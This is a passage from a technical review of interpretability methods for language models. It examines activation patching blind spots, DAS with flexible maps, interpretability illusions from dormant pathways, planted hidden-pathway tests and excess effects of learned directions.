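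For a general connection b = ma + c and an unedited value a₀, the product is (a − a₀)(b − ma − c). Kadu and colleagues prove that every polynomial in the blind space is a multiple of it. Every nonzero multiple involves an interaction between a and b. A nonzero difference of the form p(a) + q(b) can't be in the blind space, because if it is zero along the line a = a₀, q must be constant, and if it is also zero along b = ma + c, p must be constant too. A researcher with good reason to think that two components' contributions are additive therefore loses nothing by patching them one at a time.

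Kadu and colleagues use "clamping" to mean holding B at its unedited value while changing A. Clamping exposes the interaction in the table, at (4, 3), but it isn't strictly better than letting B recompute, because it can't detect the product (a − 1)(b − 3). That product is zero at every clamped state but equals 18 at (4, 9), the state we reach when B recomputes.

### Counting what is missing

A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, for the constant, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has only 4. Measurements on two lines therefore give 8 constraints, but only 7 are independent, because the lines cross at the unedited state and both include the output there. The measurements leave the other 3 dimensions of the class, or 30.0%, undetermined.

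With k components, patching one at a time gives k lines through the unedited state and 3k + 1 independent constraints. The number of coefficients grows much faster:

| Components | Coefficients | Constraints | Blind dimensions | Blind share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 71.4% |

Once we have four values on each line, more values on the same lines reduce noise but add no constraints. We can add constraints by changing several components together. A grid with four values for each component determines every coefficient, but it requires 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five.

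More prompts can also help if the same formula holds on all of them. A second prompt on which A's ordinary value is 2 adds the line a = 2, so a blind polynomial must now have (a − 1)(a − 2)(b − 2a − 1) as a factor. That leaves one blind dimension out of ten, and a third prompt with another value of A removes it. But the rest of the text may change how A and B affect the output, in which case results from different prompts can't be pooled this way.

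The 71.4% is a share of dimensions, not the probability that a circuit explanation is wrong. If the class contains only linear formulas, the share is zero for any number of components. The counts also assume straight-line connections, but transformers have other kinds too. Kadu and colleagues prove that when the signal from A to B passes through a normalisation step, the simplest blind polynomial has degree 5, so no cubic is blind. When the signal passes through a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial is blind. These results describe idealised pairs of components measured at every point along each line.

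### Weak evidence in trained models

Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of three trained models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on five tasks. For each run, they took the outputs of two attention layers and reduced each output to one number, which measures how strongly it pushes the model towards one of the task's two candidate answers. They then considered all cubic formulas in the two numbers.

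No cubic was exactly invisible to single-site patching in any run. When the earlier layer was patched, the later one scattered around a straight line, which gave every cubic a non-zero value somewhere, though many of these values were tiny. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of the product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), with m and c estimated from the recorded states, was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single-site patching. Joint patching also made many other cubics more visible, but in 180 runs this ratio was higher for the product than for at least 95% of random cubics.

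If the errors in a hypothesis behave like random noise, a ratio of ten means a researcher needs about ten times as many single-site edits to get the same evidence about the interaction. The median ratio ranged from 22 on one task to almost 4,000 on another, both in Qwen3.5-9B. At the upper end, collecting more single-site data is hardly practical, and a couple of joint edits would take far less work.

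Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. The counts also measure only how visible an interaction would be if there were one.

The results depended heavily on the range of inserted values. The single-site edits went past the values recorded on other prompts, by up to half the distance between the original value and the recorded one. In an earlier comparison, the joint edits stopped at the recorded values, and some hypotheses looked easier to test with single-site patching in 105 of the 185 runs. Giving both kinds of edit the same range reduced that number to 9. Kadu and colleagues rightly treat the effect as a flaw in the comparison, but it also bears on realism. Extreme values make some differences between formulas larger and easier to detect, so a rule against them can weaken the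 evidence even if it leaves the blind space unchanged.

### Does a head's effect carry over?

A researcher can avoid fitting formulas altogether by running the two combinations that single-site patching leaves out. Let Y(u, v) be the output when we set A to u and B to v, with 0 standing for a component's unedited value. The transport contrast is:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect before A has changed. In the table, a + b gives (9 − 7) − (6 − 4) = 0. The formula with the extra product gives (−3 + 11) − (6 − 4) = 6.

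Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They paired four S-Inhibition heads (component A) with three Name Movers (component B) and tried 256 combinations of inserted values for each pair and prompt. Changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size when averaged over the combinations, and by a median of 17.4% for the worst combination in each run.

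They then fixed their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. This time they compared the change with the full range of the Name Mover's effect. In the first experiment, that range had been about 6.5 times the typical effect. The change was below 1% of the range in all eight templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

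For this pair, a Name Mover's effect measured alone is therefore a good guide to its effect after an S-Inhibition head has changed, provided the Name Mover's output stays fixed. This condition is a major limitation because it excludes the main way S-Inhibition heads act, which is by changing the Name Movers' attention. The test shows that the two heads' contributions to the final score are nearly additive, but it can't be used to predict what the whole circuit does when an S-Inhibition head changes.

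Single-site data would have been a poor substitute. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to it and predicted the contrasts, the median error was 7.45 logits (the units of the model's raw scores), while always guessing zero gave an error of 0.010. The data constrained the interaction terms so weakly that the fit produced large, spurious interactions. A fit without interaction terms did far better on the joint edits.

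The two extra runs also create unnatural combinations, since they make a Name Mover keep an old output or take on a new one that doesn't follow from what the S-Inhibition head now writes. A strict realism rule would have excluded both runs. On this circuit, at least, the combinations had no large unexpected effect on the score.

### Which steps apply to natural states

Kadu and colleagues compare single-site with joint patching, not natural with unnatural states. Single-site patches can also be unrealistic. Overwriting B with 5 gives (1, 5), which breaks the rule b = 2a + 1 just as a joint edit can. Using their framework to assess a realism rule is therefore an inference, and only some steps of their argument carry over.

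The definition of the blind space holds for any set of states, so we can let R be the natural ones. A smaller set still never separates more hypotheses, and we can still build a blind polynomial from an equation that every state satisfies. In our example, all natural states satisfy b − 2a − 1 = 0, so b − 2a − 1 is blind, and so is its product with any polynomial. Natural states now lie on one line instead of two, so they give 4 constraints on the 10 coefficients of a cubic, which leaves 60% of the class blind. Some blind differences now involve no interaction. For example, a + b and 3a + 1 agree on every natural state, but patching B alone would expose the difference.

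The 30.0% and 71.4% don't carry over, because they count lines that single-site patching produces. The results from the 185 runs and the 2.62% don't carry over either, because they come from particular edits in particular models. In a trained network, each component has many inputs, so natural activations will usually scatter around any simple relation. We should therefore expect realistic edits to give weak evidence more often than none at all, as with the features that had a correlation of 0.99, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured in each case.

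A researcher can estimate with little work whether realistic edits can tell rival formulas apart, by recording natural activations and calculating how much the formulas' predictions differ on them. If the typical difference is large compared with the errors the formulas already make, realistic edits may be enough. If it is tiny, the researcher needs prompts or edits that break the correlation in the natural activations.

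### A flexible map can make any algorithm fit

In all these examples, we defined a and b before making any edits. DAS instead learns them in training, by adjusting the map between activations and the variables of the proposed causal model. This creates the opposite danger, that a hypothesis passes every test because training has fitted the map to it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study what happens when the matrix W in DAS gives way to any one-to-one map φ, however complicated:

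ĥ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(t), φ(s)))

Here swap exchanges the marked coordinates as in ordinary DAS. Sutter and colleagues prove that for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ makes every such edit produce exactly the output the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer.
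- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes it the clear winner.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The unedited network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second condition, and they argue that the third usually holds in practice. The theorem also covers only inserted values that come from runs on real inputs, including runs that already contain edits of the same kind. At first, this restriction seems to guarantee realism.

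A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose φ gives the activations for inputs 1, 2 and 3 the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If we copy the first coordinate from input 3 into input 1, we get (3, 1). No input has these coordinates, so φ⁻¹ can map them to any activation that isn't already in use. The pair (3, 1) identifies both inputs, so we can work out what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose an activation from which the network gives that output. The same construction works with infinitely many inputs, because there are only countably many such pairs and uncountably many activations for each output.

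The map has become a lookup table. Its first coordinate identifies the entire input, no matter which variable the algorithm is supposed to store there, and the predicted outputs come from our choice of destinations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under matching interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

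### Can training find such maps?

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce one, using reversible neural networks as maps and scoring them by the share of edits that gave the predicted output.

Their most informative experiment has a known answer. The network receives six short vectors and must decide whether x₃ = x₄ and either x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆, or both. One algorithm checks whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ both hold, then whether x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆ both hold, and returns true if either check succeeds. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄, then whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and returns true if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables.

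Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, then tested each network for both. With linear maps, the algorithm that the network used scored almost perfectly at the layer where they had trained its variables. The other algorithm scored about 75% in one set of networks and 65% in the second. With the more flexible non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both sets, so the test could no longer distinguish the algorithm a network used from the one it did not.

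They also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on name completion. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the answer. Non-linear maps scored 100% even on models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress during training, while the most flexible maps scored nearly perfectly from the start.

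These scores came from new sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. Testing on new names, or comparing a trained model with a random one, would have exposed the most absurd result. Neither check is conclusive, because a flexible map could in principle learn a general rule for computing the answer itself, which would also work on new names.

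The maps' flexibility also had limits in practice. For one algorithm that stores the first part of the input, their accuracy stayed near 50% on a yes-or-no task. They fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but reached at most 55% on 1.28 million, probably because they were too small to store the lookup table.

### Freedom in the states and freedom in the map

With fixed coordinates, adding states gives a hypothesis more chances to fail, whereas a more flexible map gives training more ways to make the hypothesis succeed. The blind space of Kadu and colleagues is meaningful only for fixed coordinates. When each hypothesis has its own trained map, it also has its own set of edited states, so two rival hypotheses may never be tested on the same states.

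The proof sends swapped coordinates to activations that no input produces. A realism rule that required an exact match with a natural activation would rule these activations out, but it would also exclude almost all steering, as Mishra and colleagues' result implies.

Requiring edited states to be close to natural ones would not be enough. Suppose some input already gives the required output by a clear margin. Because the network is continuous, all activations close enough to that input's activation give the same output, and uncountably many of them are unused. We could send (3, 1) to one of these, as close as we like to the natural activation. The output would be correct, but the experiment would still provide no evidence about the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues don't make this argument, but it needs only a small change to the last step of their proof.

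The map therefore needs its own restriction. Kadu and colleagues recommend choosing the coordinates and the hypothesis class before looking at outputs, and fitting any learned coordinates on separate prompts. In their own work, when they chose a coordinate using states from the same run they then analysed, 103 of 170 runs seemed to show that clamping could detect differences that ordinary single-site patching missed. With coordinates from a different run on the same layers, only 26 of 120 did. The two groups contain different runs, so part of the drop may have another cause.

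Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when researchers have independent reason to believe that the network stores the relevant features linearly, but they offer no general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes worries that allowing arbitrary linear maps is too permissive and that it is too restrictive. At the time, its authors knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes.

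Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the freedom entirely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that DAS with linear maps can combine a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. In their motivating example, the model uses the controlling direction on ordinary inputs, so the false match doesn't depend on activating a normally inactive part of the network.

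## Whether successful edits use pathways the model does not normally use

A linear edit can also succeed by switching on a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The best-known example comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their network has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

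The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). Unit 3 passes the input x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. Unit 2 has a large output weight but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant.

Take a target run with x = 1 and a source run with x = 5. Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching unit 1 alone does nothing because the output ignores it, and patching unit 2 alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs. But we can also patch along a direction that mixes the two, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along a direction v of length 1 means:

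ĥ = t + [v · (s − t)]v

The activations differ by s − t = (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the target's (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit has the full effect even though unit 3 still holds 1, because the patch adds half of the difference in unit 1 to unit 2, which is never active otherwise. A researcher who found this direction with DAS would probably conclude that the network stores x there.

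### The evidence from GPT-2

In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 neuron values and multiplies them by a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a learned direction into the part this matrix maps to zero and the part that affects the output, then patch only along the second part. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch relied on differences that the model doesn't use.

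They tried this on the name-completion task, where the S-Inhibition heads send the Name Mover heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to train one direction for this information in the residual stream and another in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found it unimportant for the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

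| Site | Learned direction | Only the part read later | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The three main Name Movers use one part of the residual-stream direction to direct their attention and ignore the rest. This direction works with or without the ignored part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model give the right name. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion.

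The researchers expect such illusions to be common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, every MLP layer between them also receives the information, so its neuron values differ between the two cases. Its output matrix can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later component reads. In their earlier post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This worked even better than the direction in the real MLP, so finding such a direction reveals little about what the layer has learned.

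### Does the right direction pass the test?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that included the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that seems obviously right in the three-unit network. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the part that doesn't is (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they used the first part as v in the patching formula, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The direction kept 20% of its effect, so by this test it is also an illusion.

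This calculation leaves the read part shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it, and they say that rescaling makes the result worse. In fact it restores the whole effect. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which changes the activation to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading direction then passes too:

| Direction | Output after patching | Read part, not rescaled | Read part, rescaled |
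|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

This network's output depends on the activation only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so every direction that affects the output has the same read part after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in either version. It can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output matrix reads up to 768 directions.

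Wu and colleagues' broader objection, which doesn't depend on the rescaling, is that natural activations can vary in directions the output ignores. In the three-unit network, these activations all lie on the line through (1, 0, 1). Even patching unit 3 moves the activations off that line, since no input produces (1, 0, 5). Makelov and colleagues accept that calling one unit real and another dormant is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates can give the misleading direction the role of unit 3. They reply that such a rotation in a real model would mix the activations of attention heads and MLP layers, which have different functions.

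### Disagreement over the experiments

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the gap between the two names can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap shrinks by about half but the model's answer stays the same.

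That example is far from the actual experiment. The average gap was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that circuits often spread a signal across several components, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. But DAS had to search for this direction, and a shift of that size is also what their account predicts for a layer that normally does nothing for the task.

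The criticism of their other experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues observe that success on one pair supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the patched model returns the source's answer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the later conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the illusion seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset.

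The two groups agree that many MLP layers will contain such directions. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable for a response claim, because the layer would produce this output from the edited state. But the MLP direction is misleading for a natural-mechanism claim, because swapping the layer's entire activation doesn't move the model towards the other name. Neither group could measure how often successful edits are misleading in this way, because nobody knew in advance which pathway the model normally used.

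### Planting pathways with a known effect

Liu and Chen made the route known by planting the hidden pathways themselves. Their four models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each planted unit reads the input to an MLP layer at the last token and computes:

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

Here x is the normalised input, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts and becomes active only if an edit pushes u · x above b. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time. Half used directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit could activate them by overshooting, and half used directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

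The pathways came in four kinds, which differ in how the planted units influence the model:

- Silent pathways consist of new units that push directly on the output.
- Hijacking pathways add extra input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread that input over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

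Liu and Chen used two tasks. In one, the model chose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and in the other, it chose "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways. The edits included whole-state patches, mean-difference edits and several versions of DAS. For each edit in a model with planted pathways, they switched the pathways off and checked the answer again. If a successful edit stopped working, it had relied on the planted pathways instead of the ones the model normally uses.

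### Distance as a warning sign

Distance did worse than chance at identifying which successful edits on the pronoun task had used the wrong route. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while the natural route often needs a larger edit. Selecting only successful edits therefore removes many small edits that used the natural route and keeps small ones that used the planted route.

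Their results for all edits, including failures, fit this explanation. Across all edits, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.53 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance) at identifying those in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer. Distance carries some information about whether an edit activates hidden pathways, but it is much less useful for successful edits, which are the ones researchers interpret.

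Two more elaborate measures gave inconsistent results among successful edits. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82. The behavioural test that Grant and colleagues proposed, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to natural activations, scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

Distance measures can also flag harmless edits. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful edits. At those thresholds, the three distance measures also flagged between 93% and almost 100% of the edits whose divergence was harmless because it lay in the null-space. Grant and colleagues' test flagged only 4% of these edits because it checks whether the divergence affects the output.

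### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Since the edited activation wasn't a reliable guide, Liu and Chen looked at what happens after it. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), is based on how active each later MLP neuron is in natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run. They set each neuron's range to cover all but the most extreme 0.2% of these values. They then repeat the edit, going through the later layers in order and moving any neuron outside its range back to the nearest limit. The score is:

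HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / m_typical

m is how strongly the edited run prefers its answer, m_clamped is its preference for the same answer after the neurons are restricted, and m_typical is the median strength of preference on natural prompts. A score of 1 means that restricting the neurons removed as much preference as the model has on a typical prompt. A change scores zero if no later neuron responds to it.

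In Grant and colleagues' original hidden-pathway circuit, this procedure would switch off the normally silent unit that turned a B into an A. It also worked well on the three kinds of planted pathway that push individual neurons out of range. In all four models, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at identifying which successful edits had used the wrong route. The high scores for silent pathways are almost guaranteed, because the procedure switches off the planted units and Liu and Chen defined the wrong route in nearly the same way. The results for hijacking and distributed pathways are more meaningful, but these pathways also produce exactly the kind of activity that HPC detects.

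In-range pathways are the harder test because HPC restricts neurons one at a time, so it misses states like (1, −1) in the earlier example of two matching features, where each value is normal by itself. HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it scored 0.94 on the verb task but only 0.54 on the pronoun task.

Liu and Chen tried to detect unnatural combinations by first projecting each later layer's activation onto a flat approximation of the region around its 30 nearest natural activations. This raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, the scores were still only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2 small. They describe in-range pathways as an open problem.

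HPC is also an edit, so it can have side effects. Restricting some neurons may trigger self-repair in later layers, which would make the measured loss of preference inaccurate.

### Training finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen next trained DAS in models that contained planted pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the answer. Each range covers the silent, hijacking and distributed kinds of pathway.

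| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low rate on the verb task to the strength of its natural signal there. With training, in-range pathways accounted for a smaller share of successes, 6% to 25% on the pronoun task and 7% to 38% on the verb task.

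They also tested a restricted form of DAS that couldn't use the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations varied most. If those directions contain the real signal, the restricted search should fail. With the three more visible kinds of pathway, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of pronoun examples, and between 76% and 100% of those successes relied mainly on planted pathways. This is a controlled version of Makelov and colleagues' argument, since DAS appeared to succeed even after the researchers had excluded the direction it normally used.

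Liu and Chen made the pathways strong enough that overshooting the natural range by one standard deviation changed the gap between the two answers by about 3. The percentages therefore show what training does when a strong alternative pathway is available, and an ordinary model may not have one.

In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen added a realism penalty to the DAS loss, which penalised later MLP activations for moving away from the subspace they occupy in natural runs with the intended answer. On the pronoun task, with the same three kinds of pathway, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, and it reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. DAS could therefore find natural pathways that worked almost as well, but it did not do so without the penalty.

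Unlike the CL loss described earlier, this penalty doesn't measure the edited activation. It also failed to fix restricted DAS, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still relied on the planted pathways. If a search can't reach the natural mechanism, a penalty can only make the search less likely to select the alternatives. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2 small.

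### The same check in unmodified models

To see whether ordinary models have the same problem, Liu and Chen calculated HPC in all four models without planted pathways and counted the successful edits that scored above 1. For whole-state patching, mean-difference edits and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits did so in any model and task, and none did in Qwen.

Restricted DAS gave different results in different models. In Pythia-6.9B, the search excluded the direction that DAS had found and the single direction of greatest natural variation. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. Success after excluding these two directions is therefore not enough to demonstrate an illusion, because the model may spread the real signal over more directions.

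In Qwen, the same restricted search succeeded on only 6% of verb examples, but 49 of its 154 successes (about 32%) scored above 1. Excluding the four directions of greatest variation gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 successes scored above 1, or 8 of 69 with those directions excluded. All the edits that scored above 1 were at the last token in one layer, and they pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. They were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as whole-state patches at the same place, so measuring distance would have given some warning.

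As a positive control, Liu and Chen calculated how many of the edits known to have used the wrong route in the models with planted pathways scored above 1. The share was 80% to 94% for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways, so the check misses nearly all edits that use in-range pathways.

The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that ordinary edits on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their natural range, but it is almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of normal values. The Qwen result has the same limitation, because the roughly 70% of successes below the threshold could also have used a hidden pathway. The control does not confirm that the other 30% used one, because it measures how often the check catches edits that used the wrong route, not how often it flags edits that used the right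 one. A large edit might push neurons beyond their usual range while still using the natural mechanism, and self-repair could inflate the score. Liu and Chen therefore call the Qwen cases candidates.

The check restricts only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways at other positions or pathways that work through attention. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it also examined only every other one of the later layers.

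### How part of an activation can have more effect than the whole

Another warning sign appears even without planted pathways. The directions that DAS learns often change the output more than whole-state patching does at the same site, although whole-state patching copies everything those directions contain. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, the median DAS score is two to three times the whole-state patching score. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked whether this excess comes from the network or from how researchers train the directions.

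Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, s − t, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives its rate of change in each direction. If we patch along a direction d of length 1, the activation moves by (d · Δ)d. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately:

e(d) = (d · Δ)(w · d)

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under this approximation, the effects along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed that total only if the effects along the others add up to a negative number.

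Suppose Δ = (1, 0), so the input changes only the first coordinate. The strongest direction is always halfway between Δ and w:

| Gradient w | Whole-state effect | Along the halfway direction | Perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.207 | −0.207 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In both cases, patching along the halfway direction changes the second coordinate, which the input does not affect. Whole-state patching leaves that coordinate unchanged because it also patches the perpendicular part, which cancels the change. The second row is the simplest form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one. The first row shows that the same geometry can inflate an effect at a site the network does use.

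For one pair of inputs, the largest possible effect along a single direction is:

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

In the three-unit network, where the formula is exact, it allows the source with x = 5 to raise the target's output from 1 to about 9.3. Training with an objective that always rewards a larger effect would select that direction over unit 3.

### Changing the training objective

Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer. To see how much this matters, Tanyel and Ayvaz began with the final activation before the output. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the correct size of the effect is known. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

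In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could reliably exceed this total effect, and DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect of DAS with cross-entropy was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training DAS from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised any departure from the total effect gave a median result only 3% away from it.

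Training DAS towards a value predictably brought its effect close to that value, so the size of the effect depended on the objective even though the network stayed the same. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that the direction captures the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that much of DAS's lead on CausalGym reflects this excess effect.

At earlier layers, the correct reference is the effect of whole-state patching at each site, which may be much smaller than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at 18,221 sites in six small models, where a site is the last token of one phrase at one layer. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, about 90%. Training with squared error hardly reduced the excess when the target was the total effect, but removed most of it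 when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site.

DAS also had an effect at about 4,300 sites where patching the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. The median effect was 4% of the total, but one in ten effects was larger than 43%. These effects resemble the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, and they occurred in unmodified models on ordinary tasks.

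Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review that includes the words "I cherished it". Patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their values from the unedited run, the DAS effect fell to about 9%. The edit had worked largely by making the last word attend more to "cherished". Across all sites, holding attention patterns constant in this way removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation.

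These results don't contradict Liu and Chen's low rate for ordinary edits. An edit can have too large an effect, or redirect attention, without pushing any MLP neuron at the last token far outside its range. It can also do so without moving the activation far, which is another reason not to rely on distance. The patch (d · Δ)d is never longer than Δ, so patching along a learned direction never moves the activation farther than whole-state patching does.

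Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect, and repeating the edit with attention fixed. The whole-state effect can be too low a reference, because it can miss information that the network spreads over several tokens or phrases. It also measures only the size of an effect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% versus 123.6%). The misleading direction in the three-unit network matches the whole-state effect exactly, so an objective aimed at that effect would score this direction and unit 3 equally.

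## Diffusion models as a way to keep edits realistic

Liu and Chen's realism penalty works only while an edit is being trained, so it can't help with an existing steering vector. A more general approach makes the edit first, then uses a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic examples) to move the result back towards natural states. But the generative model has no information about what the edit was meant to test, so its correction can weaken the edit or add other changes.

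### Adding noise and removing it

Most of these corrections use a diffusion model. To train one, a researcher takes a real example z₀, which could be an image or an activation, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t runs from 0 (the intact example) to 1 (pure noise). A network receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the example towards the noise. A small step in the opposite direction removes a little noise, so many such steps can turn pure noise into a new example that resembles the training data.

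The same network can correct an odd sample if we add a moderate amount of noise and then run only the remaining denoising steps. The noise hides small details, which the network replaces with ones typical of its training data, while larger features mostly survive. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original.

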